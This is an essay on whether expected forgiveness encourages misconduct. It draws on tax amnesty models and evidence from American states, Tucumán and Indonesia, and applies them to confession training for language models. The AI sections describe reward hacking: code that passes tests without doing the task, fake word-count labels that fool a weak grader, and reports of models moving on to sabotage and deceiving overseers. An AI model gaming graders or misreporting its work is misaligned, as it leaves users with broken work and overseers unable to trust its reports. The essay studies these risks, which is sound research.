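# Does expected forgiveness encourage misconduct? Tax amnesties and AI confession training

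## Why forgiveness can increase both reporting and misconduct

A tax amnesty is a period in which people who admit to evading tax pay a reduced penalty or none. Governments use amnesties to collect money they would otherwise struggle to find. *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (Gil, Holz and colleagues, 2023) counts 184 of them in 84 countries since 2000. An old worry is that taxpayers learn to wait for the next one. A shopkeeper who expects an amnesty within a few years can leave some income off this year's return, keep the unpaid tax, and settle cheaply when the amnesty opens.

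Some AI training now includes a similar arrangement. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has trained a language model to confess. When asked after giving an answer, the model writes a separate report on how far that answer broke instructions or rules. Suppose the model is asked to write software and produces code that passes the automatic tests without doing the job. The tests give it a full score. If the model then admits the trick, it earns a separate score for honesty and keeps its full score for the code. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where callers can turn themselves in, collect the reward, and keep the proceeds of the offence.

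In both cases leniency can bring to light misconduct that would otherwise stay hidden. It is less clear whether it also produces more misconduct.

### Surprise and expectation

Forgiveness gives people who have already offended a reason to come forward, so the authorities learn of more past misconduct. It also lowers the expected penalty for new misconduct among people who count on leniency when deciding whether to offend. An amnesty can encourage disclosure without encouraging new misconduct if people don't expect it until after they have acted.

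An amnesty that nobody foresaw cannot have influenced the tax returns it covers, because people filed them before they knew of it. Massachusetts came close to this in 1983, when it gave the public one day's warning of its amnesty. *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy* (Leonard and Zeckhauser, 1987) recounts this case and observes that if people believe an amnesty to be truly unique, it affects only past actions and should not change future decisions. An expected amnesty also draws out past evaders, but people who have not yet filed take it into account too, and some who would have paid may evade instead.

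It is hard to keep an amnesty a surprise. Leonard and Zeckhauser doubt that a government can commit itself to holding only one, since the reasons for the first will probably apply again. Library patrons who have seen a few amnesties on overdue books have good reason to keep theirs until the next. Governments also have a political incentive to declare amnesties, because the administration that declares one collects the money while its successors bear much of the cost. *The Occurrence of Tax Amnesties* (Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner, 2014) treats amnesties as the outcome of a strategic game between taxpayers and a government that weighs a program's costs against its benefits. In such a game, expecting an amnesty could make one more likely, because taxpayers who hold back in the hope of an amnesty add to the unpaid tax and so strengthen the case for offering one.

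Even an amnesty that nobody expected can change later behavior in other ways. Evaders often have to keep cheating to hide earlier cheating, so an amnesty makes it easier for them to be honest from then on. But an official pardon may also weaken the guilt that keeps many people honest without any audit. Leonard and Zeckhauser take both possibilities seriously, but the simple model below includes only financial gains and losses.

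### The expected cost of evading

Let g be the tax a person saves by evading. The authorities detect the evasion with probability p, and a detected evader pays S in back tax and penalties. If the person expects no amnesty, evading costs pS on average, and someone who cares only about money evades when g is larger than pS. Economists use the term "deterrence" for the reduction in misconduct that comes from this expected cost.

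Now suppose that an amnesty will arrive before any audit with probability q, and let a be everything an evader must pay to use it. If a is below pS, an evader who gets the chance will take it. The expected cost of evading becomes

(1 − q)pS + qa.

Without an amnesty, a taxpayer with g = 20, p = 0.2 and S = 150 complies, because evading costs 30 on average and gains only 20. If the taxpayer comes to expect an amnesty with a = 5 and probability q, the expected cost of evading becomes 30 − 25q. At q = 0.2 the cost is 25, and the taxpayer still complies. At q = 0.4 it equals the gain of 20, and above that evasion pays. The expectation of an amnesty can therefore make evasion worthwhile even when audits and penalties stay the same.

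The tipping point is (pS − g)/(pS − a), as long as g lies between a and pS. It falls as the amnesty gets cheaper, and it is much lower when enforcement is weak. If p is 0.15 instead of 0.2, the expected penalty is 22.5, and evasion breaks even at a one-in-seven chance of an amnesty.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the amnesty is a surprise. A taxpayer who could gain 35 by evading does so even without expecting an amnesty, because the gain exceeds the expected penalty of 30. When the amnesty opens, that taxpayer pays 5 to avoid the expected penalty, and the government learns of evasion it had only a one-in-five chance of finding. The taxpayer who could gain 20 filed honestly and has nothing to disclose.

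In Malik and Schwab's model in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties* (1991), people report less income as the probability of an amnesty rises, so the government has to weigh the lost revenue against what the amnesty brings in. In a model by Gil and colleagues, belief in a future amnesty lowers the cost of carrying unpaid tax from one year to the next, which gives debtors a reason to skip the current amnesty. Expected forgiveness can therefore reduce reporting as well as compliance if people think better terms are coming.

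A serious objection to the example is that many amnesties are less generous. An amnesty charge of 5 against a gain of 20 means that the government forgives most of the tax itself, whereas the American state programs that Leonard and Zeckhauser describe generally waived penalties but still demanded the tax, with interest. In the model, the charge a is then at least as large as the gain g, so no value of q makes evasion profitable. *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty* (Andreoni, 1991) argues more generally that if nothing changes between filing and the amnesty, no rational person plans to use it, because honest filing would have cost no more.

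But circumstances change, and an evader can wait to see how before deciding whether to come forward. Suppose the taxpayer knows that next year's audit rate will be either 5 or 35 percent, with equal probability. The average is still 20 percent, and without an amnesty evasion still costs 30 on average. Now add a standing amnesty that charges 22, the full tax plus a little interest. If audits are rare, the evader keeps quiet and faces an expected penalty of 7.5. If they are common, the evader comes forward and pays 22 instead of an expected 52.5. The average cost is now 14.75, which is less than the gain of 20. Evasion therefore pays even though the amnesty forgives none of the tax, because the evader in effect has an option to come forward only if audits are common. Andreoni gets a similar result with a different kind of uncertainty: people cheat somewhat more when they know they can buy their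 way out of the audit risk after a run of bad luck.

Beer and de Mooij (2023), in *Coming Clean on Your Taxes*, model both surprise and expected programs. Taxpayers in the model live for two periods and differ in how guilty evasion makes them feel, and the odds of detection rise between the periods. When the program is a surprise, everyone who enters it was already evading. An expected program also attracts people who would otherwise have paid in both periods. They evade while detection is unlikely and disclose once it becomes likely. In one simulation, 19 percent of taxpayers evade in each period without a program. With an expected program, 22 percent evade in the first period and 15 percent in the second.

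So the average falls slightly, to about 18.5 percent. Evasion can rise before an amnesty without rising overall, at least when detection is improving. Beer and de Mooij still find that revenue alone doesn't justify an expected program. In their model, it is worthwhile only if evasion does further harm, such as reducing other people's willingness to pay. Andreoni is more hopeful, concluding that a permanent amnesty could make a tax system fairer and more efficient even though it increases cheating. In his model, the people who cheat more because of the amnesty are the ones likely to use it, and it partly insures people who later have bad luck.

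### A price for self-reports that leaves deterrence alone

Leniency toward people who report themselves can bring offenders forward without encouraging offences. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out a charge that does this. In their model, the authorities examine people with probability p and impose a sanction s on anyone they find to have committed a harmful act. A person who reports the act pays r instead and is not examined. Offenders report if r is no higher than ps. Anyone considering the act therefore faces an expected sanction equal to the smaller of r and ps, and goes ahead if the benefit is at least that large.

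If r equals ps, the smaller of the two is still ps, so exactly the same people offend as would without self-reporting, but now all of them report. The gain is lower enforcement costs, because nobody has to examine people who have already confessed.

For the taxpayer in the example, this means raising the amnesty charge from 5 to 30. The expected cost of evading is then 30 whatever the probability of an amnesty, so expecting one makes no difference. The table shows the expected cost of evading at three charges. Evasion pays only when that cost is below the gain of 20.

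| Probability of an amnesty (q) | Cost if a = 5 | Cost if a = 20 | Cost if a = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 26 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 24 | 30 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 30 |

A charge of 30 is four-fifths less than the 150 that a detected evader pays, but it leaves deterrence unchanged. Whether a discount encourages misconduct depends on how the charge compares with the *expected* penalty, not on the size of the discount alone. The charge can be somewhat higher for people who dislike risk, since they would pay more than 30 to escape a one-in-five chance of losing 150. Kaplow and Shavell show that their main results still hold when people dislike risk.

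The result is more fragile when people differ, or learn something between the offence and the report. Kaplow and Shavell list reasons why some offenders stay silent: the discount may be too small, they may underestimate the risk, they may not realize that they broke a rule, or they may know that detection is unlikely in their own case. Offenders in the last group are hard to attract without encouraging others to offend. An evader who faces only a 5 percent chance of detection has an expected penalty of 7.5 and will not report if the charge for doing so is 30. Cutting the charge to 7.5 could reach that person, but the taxpayer who was honest when the charge was 30 would then do better by evading and reporting.

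The uncertain audit rate causes a similar problem. With a fixed charge of 30, an evader who waits to see whether audits run at 5 or 35 percent pays 18.75 on average, so evasion is again worth it. Adjusting the charge to the current risk, at 7.5 in the lax year and 52.5 in the strict one, restores the average of 30. By the same logic, Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses while the police have little evidence, and a small one once the police have a lot.

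### Rewards and reward hacking

For a language model, training takes the place of fines and audits. The model generates text according to probabilities, which depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers inside it. Reinforcement learning changes those numbers based on how the model's responses score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets a reward, and over time learns to produce the kinds of answers that score well. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model need not want the reward for this to work.

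The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, an AI judge following written criteria, or a program that runs tests. Each is a proxy for what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r\*(x, y) for the true objective and r̃(x, y) for the proxy used in training, where y is the response to a prompt x. Reward hacking occurs when training makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score highest on the proxy but do worse on the true objective, because they exploit a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task.

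In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes the letter and labels each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", although the true counts differ. The grader in that experiment was a weaker model that counted badly, so the labels could fool it.

In Barak and colleagues' example of a programming task, an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, and a hack has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. If the model tries each approach a hundred times, training rewards about ten honest attempts and fifty hacks. These rewards make the model hack more often, which earns it still more reward for hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such exploitation as frequent. Both that survey and the one by Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models that learn small shortcuts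 can go on to more serious misconduct, including sabotage and deceiving the people who oversee them.

### Learning without expecting

In the tax model, an amnesty can influence a taxpayer's return only through q, which is a belief. Reinforcement learning can change behavior without a belief about the reward. The reward arrives after the response, and the resulting update makes similar responses more likely whether or not the AI model represented the reward beforehand. An AI model that had never been asked to confess could find a way to cheat a test by chance, receive the score, and become more likely to cheat on the next one.

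A government can limit the damage from an amnesty by not announcing it until the day it opens. Surprise offers no such protection in AI training, because training repeats the same sequence many times. If leniency reliably follows cheating, the scores can shape the model's behavior even if the model doesn't predict the leniency. The term "anticipated forgiveness" therefore has to cover both leniency that someone expects when choosing misconduct and leniency that reliably follows it.

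The effect of forgiveness also depends on what would have happened without it. A cheat that fools the grader earns its score whether or not the model confesses afterwards, and that score alone reinforces cheating. OpenAI notes that many tasks have no definitive label for whether the model complied; if they did, trainers could penalize the violation directly. Confession training therefore forgives many penalties that trainers could not have imposed, just as a tax amnesty forgives many fines that auditors would never have collected. Confession makes cheating more attractive only if the admission, or the score it earns, adds to what the cheat would have earned anyway. OpenAI tries to prevent this by never letting the honesty score change the score for the main answer.

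Expecting forgiveness may still affect whether a model cheats. Wang and colleagues point out that large models can reason about their own evaluation. A model that had learned in training that admissions carry no penalty could, in principle, use that fact when deciding whether to cheat, as the shopkeeper does when filling in the tax return. Its q would then be close to 1 wherever models are routinely asked to confess.

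## Tax amnesties in the American states

American states have held more than a hundred tax amnesties since the early 1980s, many of them in states that had already held one. State tax revenues therefore offer some evidence of how people behave when they expect forgiveness.

### How a state amnesty works

The legislature usually passes a law that opens the amnesty for a few weeks or months and lists the taxes it covers. People and companies that owe these taxes can file the missing returns and pay, and the state drops the penalties and agrees not to prosecute. States differ on whether they also charge interest. Michigan's 2011 amnesty, which Hubach describes in an article for the Tax Foundation, a research group, lasted 45 days and charged the tax plus interest. It was the state's third since 1986. Oklahoma waived both penalties and interest in 2008, according to the Tax Foundation's *Oklahoma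 Raises $81 Million in Tax Amnesty, but is that a Success?* (2008), so a company that had held back its tax paid no more than one that had paid on time.

Leonard and Zeckhauser note that states often exclude people they have already told of a suspected debt, or give them only partial relief. Massachusetts let known debtors into its 1983–84 amnesty, and they made up 39 percent of the participants. About 60 percent of participants had not filed a return with the state. Only 1 percent came forward to correct a return they had already filed, although people who underreport their income are a standard case in economic models of amnesties.

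Bayer and colleagues count 116 state amnesties between 1981 and 2011, with 33 in the 1980s, 18 in the 1990s and 65 after that. Only five states held none, while Arizona, Florida, Louisiana and New York held five each. The average amnesty lasted 88 days in the 1980s and about 75 days in later decades. An amnesty typically brought in about a third of one percent of the state's total revenue, and never more than about 1.5 percent. Repeat amnesties were common, but *An Examination of Firms' Responses to Tax Forgiveness* (Shevlin, Thornock and Williams, 2016) reports an average gap of ten years among states that offered more than one on corporate income tax. Someone who stops paying taxes in the hope of another amnesty may therefore have to wait a long time.

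### Skipping payments once an amnesty is in sight

The wait is much shorter once a state starts preparing an amnesty. New York's legislature received the bill for the 1985 amnesty in February and passed it in April, and the amnesty opened in November. Delaware's governor included the 2009 amnesty in his election platform the year before. Tax departments also advertise amnesties in advance so that people will use them.

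Ross and Buckwalter (2013), in *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties*, point out that a business that expects an amnesty could delay its tax payments on purpose. A shop that collects sales tax has to pass it on to the state every few weeks. If the owner knows that an amnesty will open in the fall, the shop can keep the summer's tax, use it in place of a bank loan, and hand it over without a penalty when the amnesty opens. In the expected-cost model, the probability of an amnesty is then close to 1. Ross and Buckwalter call people who do this strategically delinquent, and people who fall behind for unrelated reasons incidentally delinquent.

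The two groups look the same in a state's accounts, so Ross and Buckwalter use a difference in amnesty rules to tell them apart. Of the 106 amnesties they list from 1982 to 2011, 81 excluded recent debts. The cutoff ranged from about ten weeks to three years before the amnesty opened, with a median of eight months. A business gains by skipping a payment shortly before an amnesty unless the amnesty excludes recent debts. If some taxpayers are strategic, revenue in the months before an amnesty should therefore fall less in states that exclude those debts.

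For each quarter in the run-up to an amnesty, Ross and Buckwalter compare a state's tax revenue per person, R, with the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. In simplified form, they estimate

ln R(now) − ln R(a year ago) = d × Exclude + other factors,

where Exclude is 1 if the amnesty will not cover debts from that quarter and 0 if it will. A positive d means that revenue grew faster where people could not use the amnesty for new debts. For the taxes that each amnesty clearly covered, d was 0.041 in the nine months before an amnesty and 0.064 in the twelve months before. Both are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. For all taxes together the estimates were 0.030 and 0.046, and neither reached that level.

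Ross and Buckwalter calculate from the all-taxes estimates that strategic delays accounted for 4.3 to 6.4 percent of what an average amnesty recovers, or 12.9 to 16.5 percent using a second statistical method. These shares are unreliable because the calculation appears to mix units. It divides 0.030, a change in the logarithm of revenue, by 0.7, the percentage of state tax revenue that an average amnesty brings in. But a logarithmic change of 0.030 is about 3 percent, not 0.03 percent. If the 0.7 percent refers to a year's revenue, a 3 percent shortfall in a single quarter would roughly equal everything an average amnesty recovers. Delayed payments that large are hard to believe. The results support the claim that some taxpayers delay, but they don't give a usable estimate of how much money is involved.

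A recession could also explain weak revenue before an amnesty, since states short of money are more likely to hold one. The study's design addresses this fairly well because every quarter in the data comes shortly before an amnesty, so hard times that lead to amnesties should affect states both with and without the exclusion. Ross and Buckwalter also control for unemployment, personal income and the calendar year.

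The result could still be misleading if states that exclude recent debts differ in some other way. Ross and Buckwalter found no public discussion linking the exclusion to strategic delay. Officials seem to have adopted it to keep the amnesty from interfering with ordinary debt collection, or because an earlier amnesty had it. If some officials adopted it because they expected delays, the basic estimates would be too low. The second method is meant to correct for this by predicting the exclusion from two features of a state: whether federal auditors are especially active there and whether it has a corporate income tax. But corporate tax receipts swing with the economy, so states without such a tax may have steadier revenue for reasons unrelated to amnesties.

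Revenue growth in the last quarter before an amnesty also fits poorly, because in the raw averages it was faster in the states *without* an exclusion. Ross and Buckwalter suggest that a taxpayer who stops paying that late may not count as delinquent in time to use the amnesty.

Excluding recent debts lets a state advertise an amnesty without forgiving people who respond to the advertisement by not paying, but it also shuts out people who recently fell behind by accident. A typical exclusion of eight months does little to deter a company that evades tax this year because it expects an amnesty in five years, since its debt will be old enough to qualify by then.

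### Companies after one, two and three amnesties

Shevlin and colleagues look for these longer-range effects in the accounts of publicly traded companies. Between 1980 and 2012, 39 states held 99 amnesties that covered corporate income tax, and 30 of those states held more than one. Shevlin and colleagues calculate each company's effective state tax rate for each year by dividing its state tax expense by its domestic profit before tax. They treat a lower rate as a sign of greater "tax aggressiveness", which ranges from tax planning that may be legal to claims that would probably fail an audit.

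Shevlin and colleagues match each yearly observation of a company based in an amnesty state with one from the same year and industry, for a company based in a state that never held such an amnesty. The paired companies are similar in size and, as far as possible, in profitability. Using 56,497 of these pairs, the researchers test whether tax rates fell more after an amnesty among companies based in the state that held it than among their matches.

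In one of the main estimates, companies' effective tax rate fell by 0.72 percentage points after their home state's first amnesty, compared with an average rate of 5.5 percent. Across specifications, the fall ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 points. When Shevlin and colleagues grouped companies by how many amnesties their home state had held, the rate was 0.64 points lower after one, 0.69 points lower after two and 1.25 points lower after three or more. The difference between one and two amnesties is too small to distinguish from chance, so the growth with repetition comes almost entirely from states with at least three.

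Only smaller companies responded clearly. Shevlin and colleagues offer two explanations. State auditors probably watch the largest companies constantly, so those companies learn little from an amnesty about their chances of getting caught. The effective tax rate is also a better measure for small companies, because it blends the taxes of every state where a company operates, and small companies operate in fewer states. They estimate that the average amnesty cost its state about $28 million in corporate tax from these smaller companies over the following years. An average amnesty recovers about $100 million.

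The comparison states are a problem because few states have never held a corporate amnesty, and many of those don't tax corporate income. Companies based in taxing states had more to gain from tax planning, and new methods became available during the period, such as moving profits to a holding company in Delaware. If avoidance grew steadily in taxing states, rates would look lower after an amnesty than before it, and lowest after the third because third amnesties came latest. Controls for each year and each state do not remove a trend that differs between the two groups.

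Shevlin and colleagues report that their results generally held when they dropped companies in states without a corporate income tax. A stricter check compares only the two years before an amnesty with the two years after, which leaves little time for a slow trend to build up. In that test, the rate fell by 0.25 points after a first amnesty, with no detectable change after a second and only weak evidence of a fall after a third. Shevlin and colleagues reply that companies often need years to put a tax plan in place. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a growing effect comes from the comparison most exposed to long-term trends.

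The data also cannot show why companies changed their behavior. A company might have expected another amnesty, which would be a response to anticipated forgiveness. But it might instead have learned from the amnesty that many others had evaded taxes without getting caught, and concluded that audits are weak.

### Falling yields and tight budgets

If taxpayers learn to wait for amnesties, repeated ones should affect a state's total revenue. Luitel and Sobel (2007), in *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties*, looked for this effect in quarterly tax data. According to Shevlin and colleagues' summary, later amnesties brought in less money while they were open and made the long-run losses larger. Luitel (2005), in *Essays on value added tax evasion and tax amnesty programs*, reports the same pattern and adds results for three states, using data from 1980 to 2002. In Maine and West Virginia,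 revenue rose during the amnesty and fell in the long run. Colorado's amnesty had no short-run or long-run effect on revenue.

A second amnesty may raise less money because the first one worked. A state's first amnesty draws on decades of unpaid tax, and the people who come forward may start paying regularly, which leaves less to collect the next time. This would explain the smaller yield but not why total revenue fell afterward.

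Shevlin and colleagues relay an objection from Mikesell and Ross that low revenue may cause repeated amnesties rather than result from them. A state in a long slump collects less tax, holds an amnesty to fill the gap, and continues to collect less because the slump continues. *An Examination of the Relation between State Fiscal Health and Amnesty Enactment* makes this more plausible, finding that fiscal stress was the main determinant of both first and repeated amnesties between 1982 and 2005. *State income tax amnesties* (Dubin, Graetz and Wilde, 1992) had concluded that in the 1980s the money a state could expect from an amnesty mattered more in the decision to hold one than the condition of its budget.

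Dubin and colleagues also identify a less obvious common cause of unpaid tax and amnesties. The federal Internal Revenue Service cut its audit rate almost in half between 1980 and 1988. They estimate that if the rate had stayed constant, the average state would have been about a quarter less likely to have held an amnesty by 1988. Fewer audits probably also made evasion more attractive, so unpaid tax and amnesties could have risen together even if no taxpayer expected to be forgiven.

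Other evidence on yields is less gloomy. Bayer and colleagues find that amnesties collected about the same share of state revenue in the 2000s as in the 1980s, although many of the later ones were repeats. But the repeat amnesties may have matched earlier yields by offering taxpayers a better deal. Mikesell and Ross (2012), in *Fast Money?*, argue that the main purpose of state amnesties has shifted from improving tax administration to raising as much revenue as possible. Luitel and Mahar (2013), in *Is a tax amnesty a good fiscal policy?*, discuss findings that state amnesties raise revenue at first and do no lasting harm to compliance, and they point out statistical pitfalls in that literature. The evidence that amnesties reduce total revenue in the long run is therefore suggestive but contested.

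### Why "never again" is hard to believe

States often advertise an amnesty as a last chance. Bayer and colleagues' model shows why taxpayers may doubt that claim, even when the officials who make it are sincere.

A taxpayer in the model chooses how much income, x, to hide. Hiding one more dollar saves the tax t immediately. Later, with probability q, an amnesty opens and the taxpayer pays t on that dollar after all. If there is no amnesty, the authorities may still discover the evasion, with probability p, and the extra hidden dollar then adds F′(x) to the fine. This addition grows with the amount hidden. The taxpayer gives future payments only a fraction δ of the weight of present ones, and hides income up to the point where

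t = δ[qt + (1 − q)pF′(x)].

If δ is 1, the probability of an amnesty, q, cancels out of the equation, which matches Andreoni's point that nobody gains by planning to pay the same tax later. But Bayer and colleagues argue that most people give future payments less than full weight, citing psychological research on how readily people put off unpleasant events. When δ is below 1, a higher q leads people to hide more.

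In one example, the tax rate is 0.3, the detection probability is 0.25, δ is 0.75 and the fine equals the square of hidden income. A taxpayer with an income of 2 hides 0.8 if there is no chance of an amnesty, 1.0 if the chance is 50 percent, and 1.6 if it is 80 percent. When an amnesty opens, the taxpayer discloses all but 0.6.

In the model, the government sees how much income people have declared and then decides whether to hold an amnesty. It holds one if the extra revenue outweighs the political damage from annoying honest taxpayers and looking weak. Taxpayers don't know exactly how much weight the government gives that damage, but they can estimate how likely an amnesty is. The more likely they think it is, the less income they declare, which strengthens the case for an amnesty and makes one more likely. In equilibrium, the probability that taxpayers expect equals the probability that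 their behavior produces.

When the government's need for money is modest, the example has one outcome, in which an amnesty is unlikely. When the need is greater, two more outcomes become possible. In both, taxpayers declare almost nothing and an amnesty is nearly certain. Two states with the same taxes, audits and budgets could therefore have very different levels of evasion because their taxpayers started with different expectations about an amnesty.

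A promise never to repeat an amnesty does not by itself change these incentives. It matters only if breaking it would harm the government more than the revenue from another amnesty would help. Officials also can't bind their successors, who may face a worse budget.

Bayer and colleagues test the model on the 50 states from 1981 to 2011. States were more likely to hold an amnesty when their spending was high, their revenue was low and their debt was growing. This fits the model, but recessions could also explain it more simply. The model's more distinctive prediction concerns taxpayers' expectations. Nobody surveyed taxpayers about these, so Bayer and colleagues use the number of amnesties across the country in the previous year as a stand-in. Each additional amnesty raised a state's probability of holding one by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average annual probability of roughly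 7 percent.

This stand-in is the weak point of the test because legislators also follow what other states do and copy it. Ross and Buckwalter report that Indiana designed its 2005 amnesty after reviewing ten recent ones elsewhere. A national recession can also push many states toward amnesties within two or three years. Either copying or a recession would produce the same pattern without any change in what taxpayers expected. If taxpayers form expectations, their own state's record should matter most to them. But when Bayer and colleagues added a measure of whether the state had gone eight years without an amnesty under the same party, it made no significant difference. The argument that amnesties are partly self-fulfilling is sound in theory, but the state data do little to confirm it.

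### Forgiveness followed by stricter enforcement

Leonard and Zeckhauser accept that an amnesty on its own could encourage evasion. They argue for an amnesty followed by tougher enforcement. Penalties fall for a short time and then rise above their old level, which gives evaders a reason to come forward during the amnesty and everyone more reason to pay afterwards. In the expected-cost model, the tougher enforcement raises both the chance of detection and the penalty, which could more than offset any hope of another amnesty.

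Leonard and Zeckhauser give mainly political reasons for combining stricter enforcement with an amnesty. Without one, people who evaded taxes while the state hardly tried to stop them would feel that it had changed the rules on them. After an amnesty, anyone the state catches has turned down a fair offer. Legislators might also refuse to vote for harsh penalties without some leniency in exchange. Leonard and Zeckhauser therefore compare the combination with the lax enforcement they expect would otherwise continue.

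Massachusetts is the main example. Before its amnesty opened in October 1983, the state seized the assets of suspected delinquents and closed restaurants and hotels. A new law made some flagrant evasion a felony and funded more staff and computers. The most optimistic officials had expected the amnesty to raise no more than $20 million, but it drew 52,000 applications and raised $85 million. The state estimated that better voluntary compliance was worth another $480 million over the next two fiscal years.

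Leonard and Zeckhauser find a similar pattern across states. Tax revenue in the states that held amnesties in 1984 and 1985 grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than in other states from 1980 to 1983, then half a point faster from 1983 to 1985. The shift was larger in states whose amnesties collected more.

Recessions complicate this evidence too, but here they would make amnesties look better than they are. A state whose revenue has grown unusually slowly is likely to hold an amnesty, and its revenue is likely to recover with or without one. Leonard and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their estimate of the total gain assumes no such rebound. They had only a year or two of data after each amnesty, too little to show whether taxpayers had begun to wait for the next one. They also had no comparison group of states that tightened enforcement without an amnesty, so they couldn't tell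 whether the amnesties contributed anything. Laboratory experiments can vary amnesties and enforcement separately.

Taxpayers' expectations about the next amnesty may also affect compliance. In Alm and Beck's theoretical analysis, *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues* (1990), an amnesty can improve compliance if people expect a future one to come with tougher enforcement, but reduce it if they expect lax enforcement. Leonard and Zeckhauser's package therefore depends on the state's reputation for following through.

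States have often not kept the promises they made when offering tax amnesties. Ross and Buckwalter, drawing on Mikesell and Ross, say that the stricter enforcement that followed amnesties disappeared over time, although some more recent programs, including those in Maryland and New Jersey, did come with higher fines. Massachusetts presented its 1983 amnesty as a chance that would never be repeated, but it held others in 2002, 2003 and 2010.

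Taxpayers might find a rule about who may take part in an amnesty easier to believe than a promise not to hold another one. *Tax Amnesties, Recidivism, and the Need for Reform* (Alm and Soled 2021) proposes barring anyone who has used one amnesty from later ones for the same type of tax in the same jurisdiction. The state could then hold another amnesty without forgiving the same people twice. However, someone who has never used an amnesty could still evade now and use a later one.

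## Repeated amnesties abroad and in the laboratory

The Argentine province of Tucumán held 17 tax amnesties between May 1978 and September 1999, about one every 15 months, so businesses there had good reason to expect more. Sanchez Villalba (2017), in *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties*, found that the amnesties had no long-run effect on the province's tax revenue. Revenue should have fallen if expecting forgiveness encourages evasion.

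### Seventeen amnesties in Tucumán

All 17 amnesties covered the province's sales tax, which took about 2.5 percent of a firm's sales. In the last 13, a firm could pay a fee to be exempt from audits, so the province didn't learn how much the firm had really sold. An amnesty stayed open for a little over two months on average.

Sanchez Villalba expected the amnesties to reduce revenue, since they lowered the penalty for evasion. The study compares monthly sales tax revenue per person with the province's economic output per person, which stands in for total sales. The tax rate barely changed, so revenue should follow output unless evasion changed. Two months after an amnesty began, revenue rose by about 6 percent of its monthly average, probably because most firms paid just before the deadline. The province lost the same amount the following month. On this evidence, the amnesties brought payments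 forward without adding to them, and did no lasting harm.

The long-run finding is weaker than it looks. In simplified form, the estimated equation is

change in revenue = 0.45 × (A two months ago − A three months ago) + other factors,

where A is 1 in a month with an amnesty and 0 in any other month. The other factors are past revenue and output. Whatever revenue gains when A goes from 0 to 1, it loses when A returns to 0, so an equation of this form cannot produce a lasting effect of either sign. To look for one, the equation would need a separate term for A itself. Sanchez Villalba may have tried such a term and dropped it, but the paper reports no estimate. The study also removes long-term trends from the data, which would hide a slow decline in compliance over the two decades.

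Even with a better equation, the effect of amnesties on evasion in Tucumán would be hard to measure, because businesses there could expect another amnesty at almost any time. If frequent amnesties had raised evasion early on and kept it high, the months after an amnesty would look much like any others. Detecting that increase would require a comparison with a similar province that held few amnesties.

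Deterrence may also have been so weak already that the amnesties could do little to reduce it. The fine was about 25 percent of the evaded tax. If firms had to pay it on top of the tax, a firm that cared only about money would gain by evading unless its chance of getting caught was above 80 percent. The tax agency would not disclose how often it audited firms, and Sanchez Villalba suspects that its audits performed poorly.

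Finally, steady revenue doesn't imply steady evasion, as a model in Bagirgan's *Repeated Tax Amnesties* (2020) shows. Suppose the tax is 30 percent of income and evaders have a 10 percent chance of losing everything they earned. Taxpayers also dislike evading, by amounts spread evenly from zero to the equivalent of their whole income. Without an amnesty, evasion saves 20 percent of income on average, so the fifth of taxpayers who dislike it less than that evade. Revenue is then 26 percent of total income.

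If taxpayers are almost sure of an amnesty, nearly two-fifths of them evade at first. The government sets the amnesty charge after taxpayers have filed, and it does best by charging slightly less than the full tax. About half of the evaders then come forward. Revenue is again about 26 percent of income, even though almost twice as many people evaded at first, so a study of total revenue would find no effect.

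In the best-known American study of this kind, *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, Alm and Beck (1993) used monthly data to study Colorado's 1985 amnesty and concluded that a typical amnesty seems unlikely to compromise voluntary compliance. But Colorado introduced stiffer penalties afterward, and according to Sanchez Villalba's summary, Alm and Beck thought revenue might well have fallen without them. Their result is reassuring about a single amnesty followed by tougher enforcement, which is very different from the situation in a province that forgives evaders every 15 months.

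### Indonesia's five amnesties

Indonesia has held amnesties less often but on a much larger scale. *Repeated Tax Amnesties in Indonesia* (Indradi, 2023) lists five, in 1964, 1984, 2008, 2016 and 2022. The 1964 amnesty raised more than twice its target. The 1984 amnesty accompanied a switch to self-assessment, in which taxpayers calculate their own tax, and raised little. The 2008 program, known as the sunset policy, waived penalties but not the tax itself.

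The 2016 amnesty was far more generous. People who declared hidden assets paid 2 to 10 percent of their value, depending on how soon they came forward and whether the assets were in Indonesia or abroad. Some small businesses paid 0.5 percent. Over nine months, about 973,000 taxpayers declared assets worth 4,884 trillion rupiah and paid 114.5 trillion. In 2022 the government opened what it called a voluntary disclosure program, at rates of 6 to 18 percent. The 248,000 participants paid 61 trillion rupiah.

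Indradi concludes that the amnesties were successful in the short run but probably harmed compliance later. Part of the evidence is that income tax revenue fell in 2017, as the 2016 amnesty was ending. But amnesty payments had inflated the 2016 total. Indradi's own figures, in trillions of rupiah, look different without those payments:

| Year | Income tax with amnesty payments | Income tax without them | Growth without them |
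|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 602 | 602 | 10% |
| 2016 | 666 | 563 | −7% |
| 2017 | 647 | 636 | 13% |
| 2018 | 750 | 750 | 18% |
| 2019 | 772 | 772 | 3% |

Ordinary income tax receipts fell during the amnesty and then grew quickly for two years. They may have fallen in 2016 because some people paid for the amnesty with money set aside for their regular taxes. Deliberate delay is a less likely explanation, since the amnesty forgave nothing owed for 2016 or later. The recovery doesn't show that the amnesty improved compliance. The Jakarta Post's *Tax amnesty vol 2 the moral hazard and recidivism* (2022) points out that the government was also strengthening enforcement and joining an international exchange of financial information.

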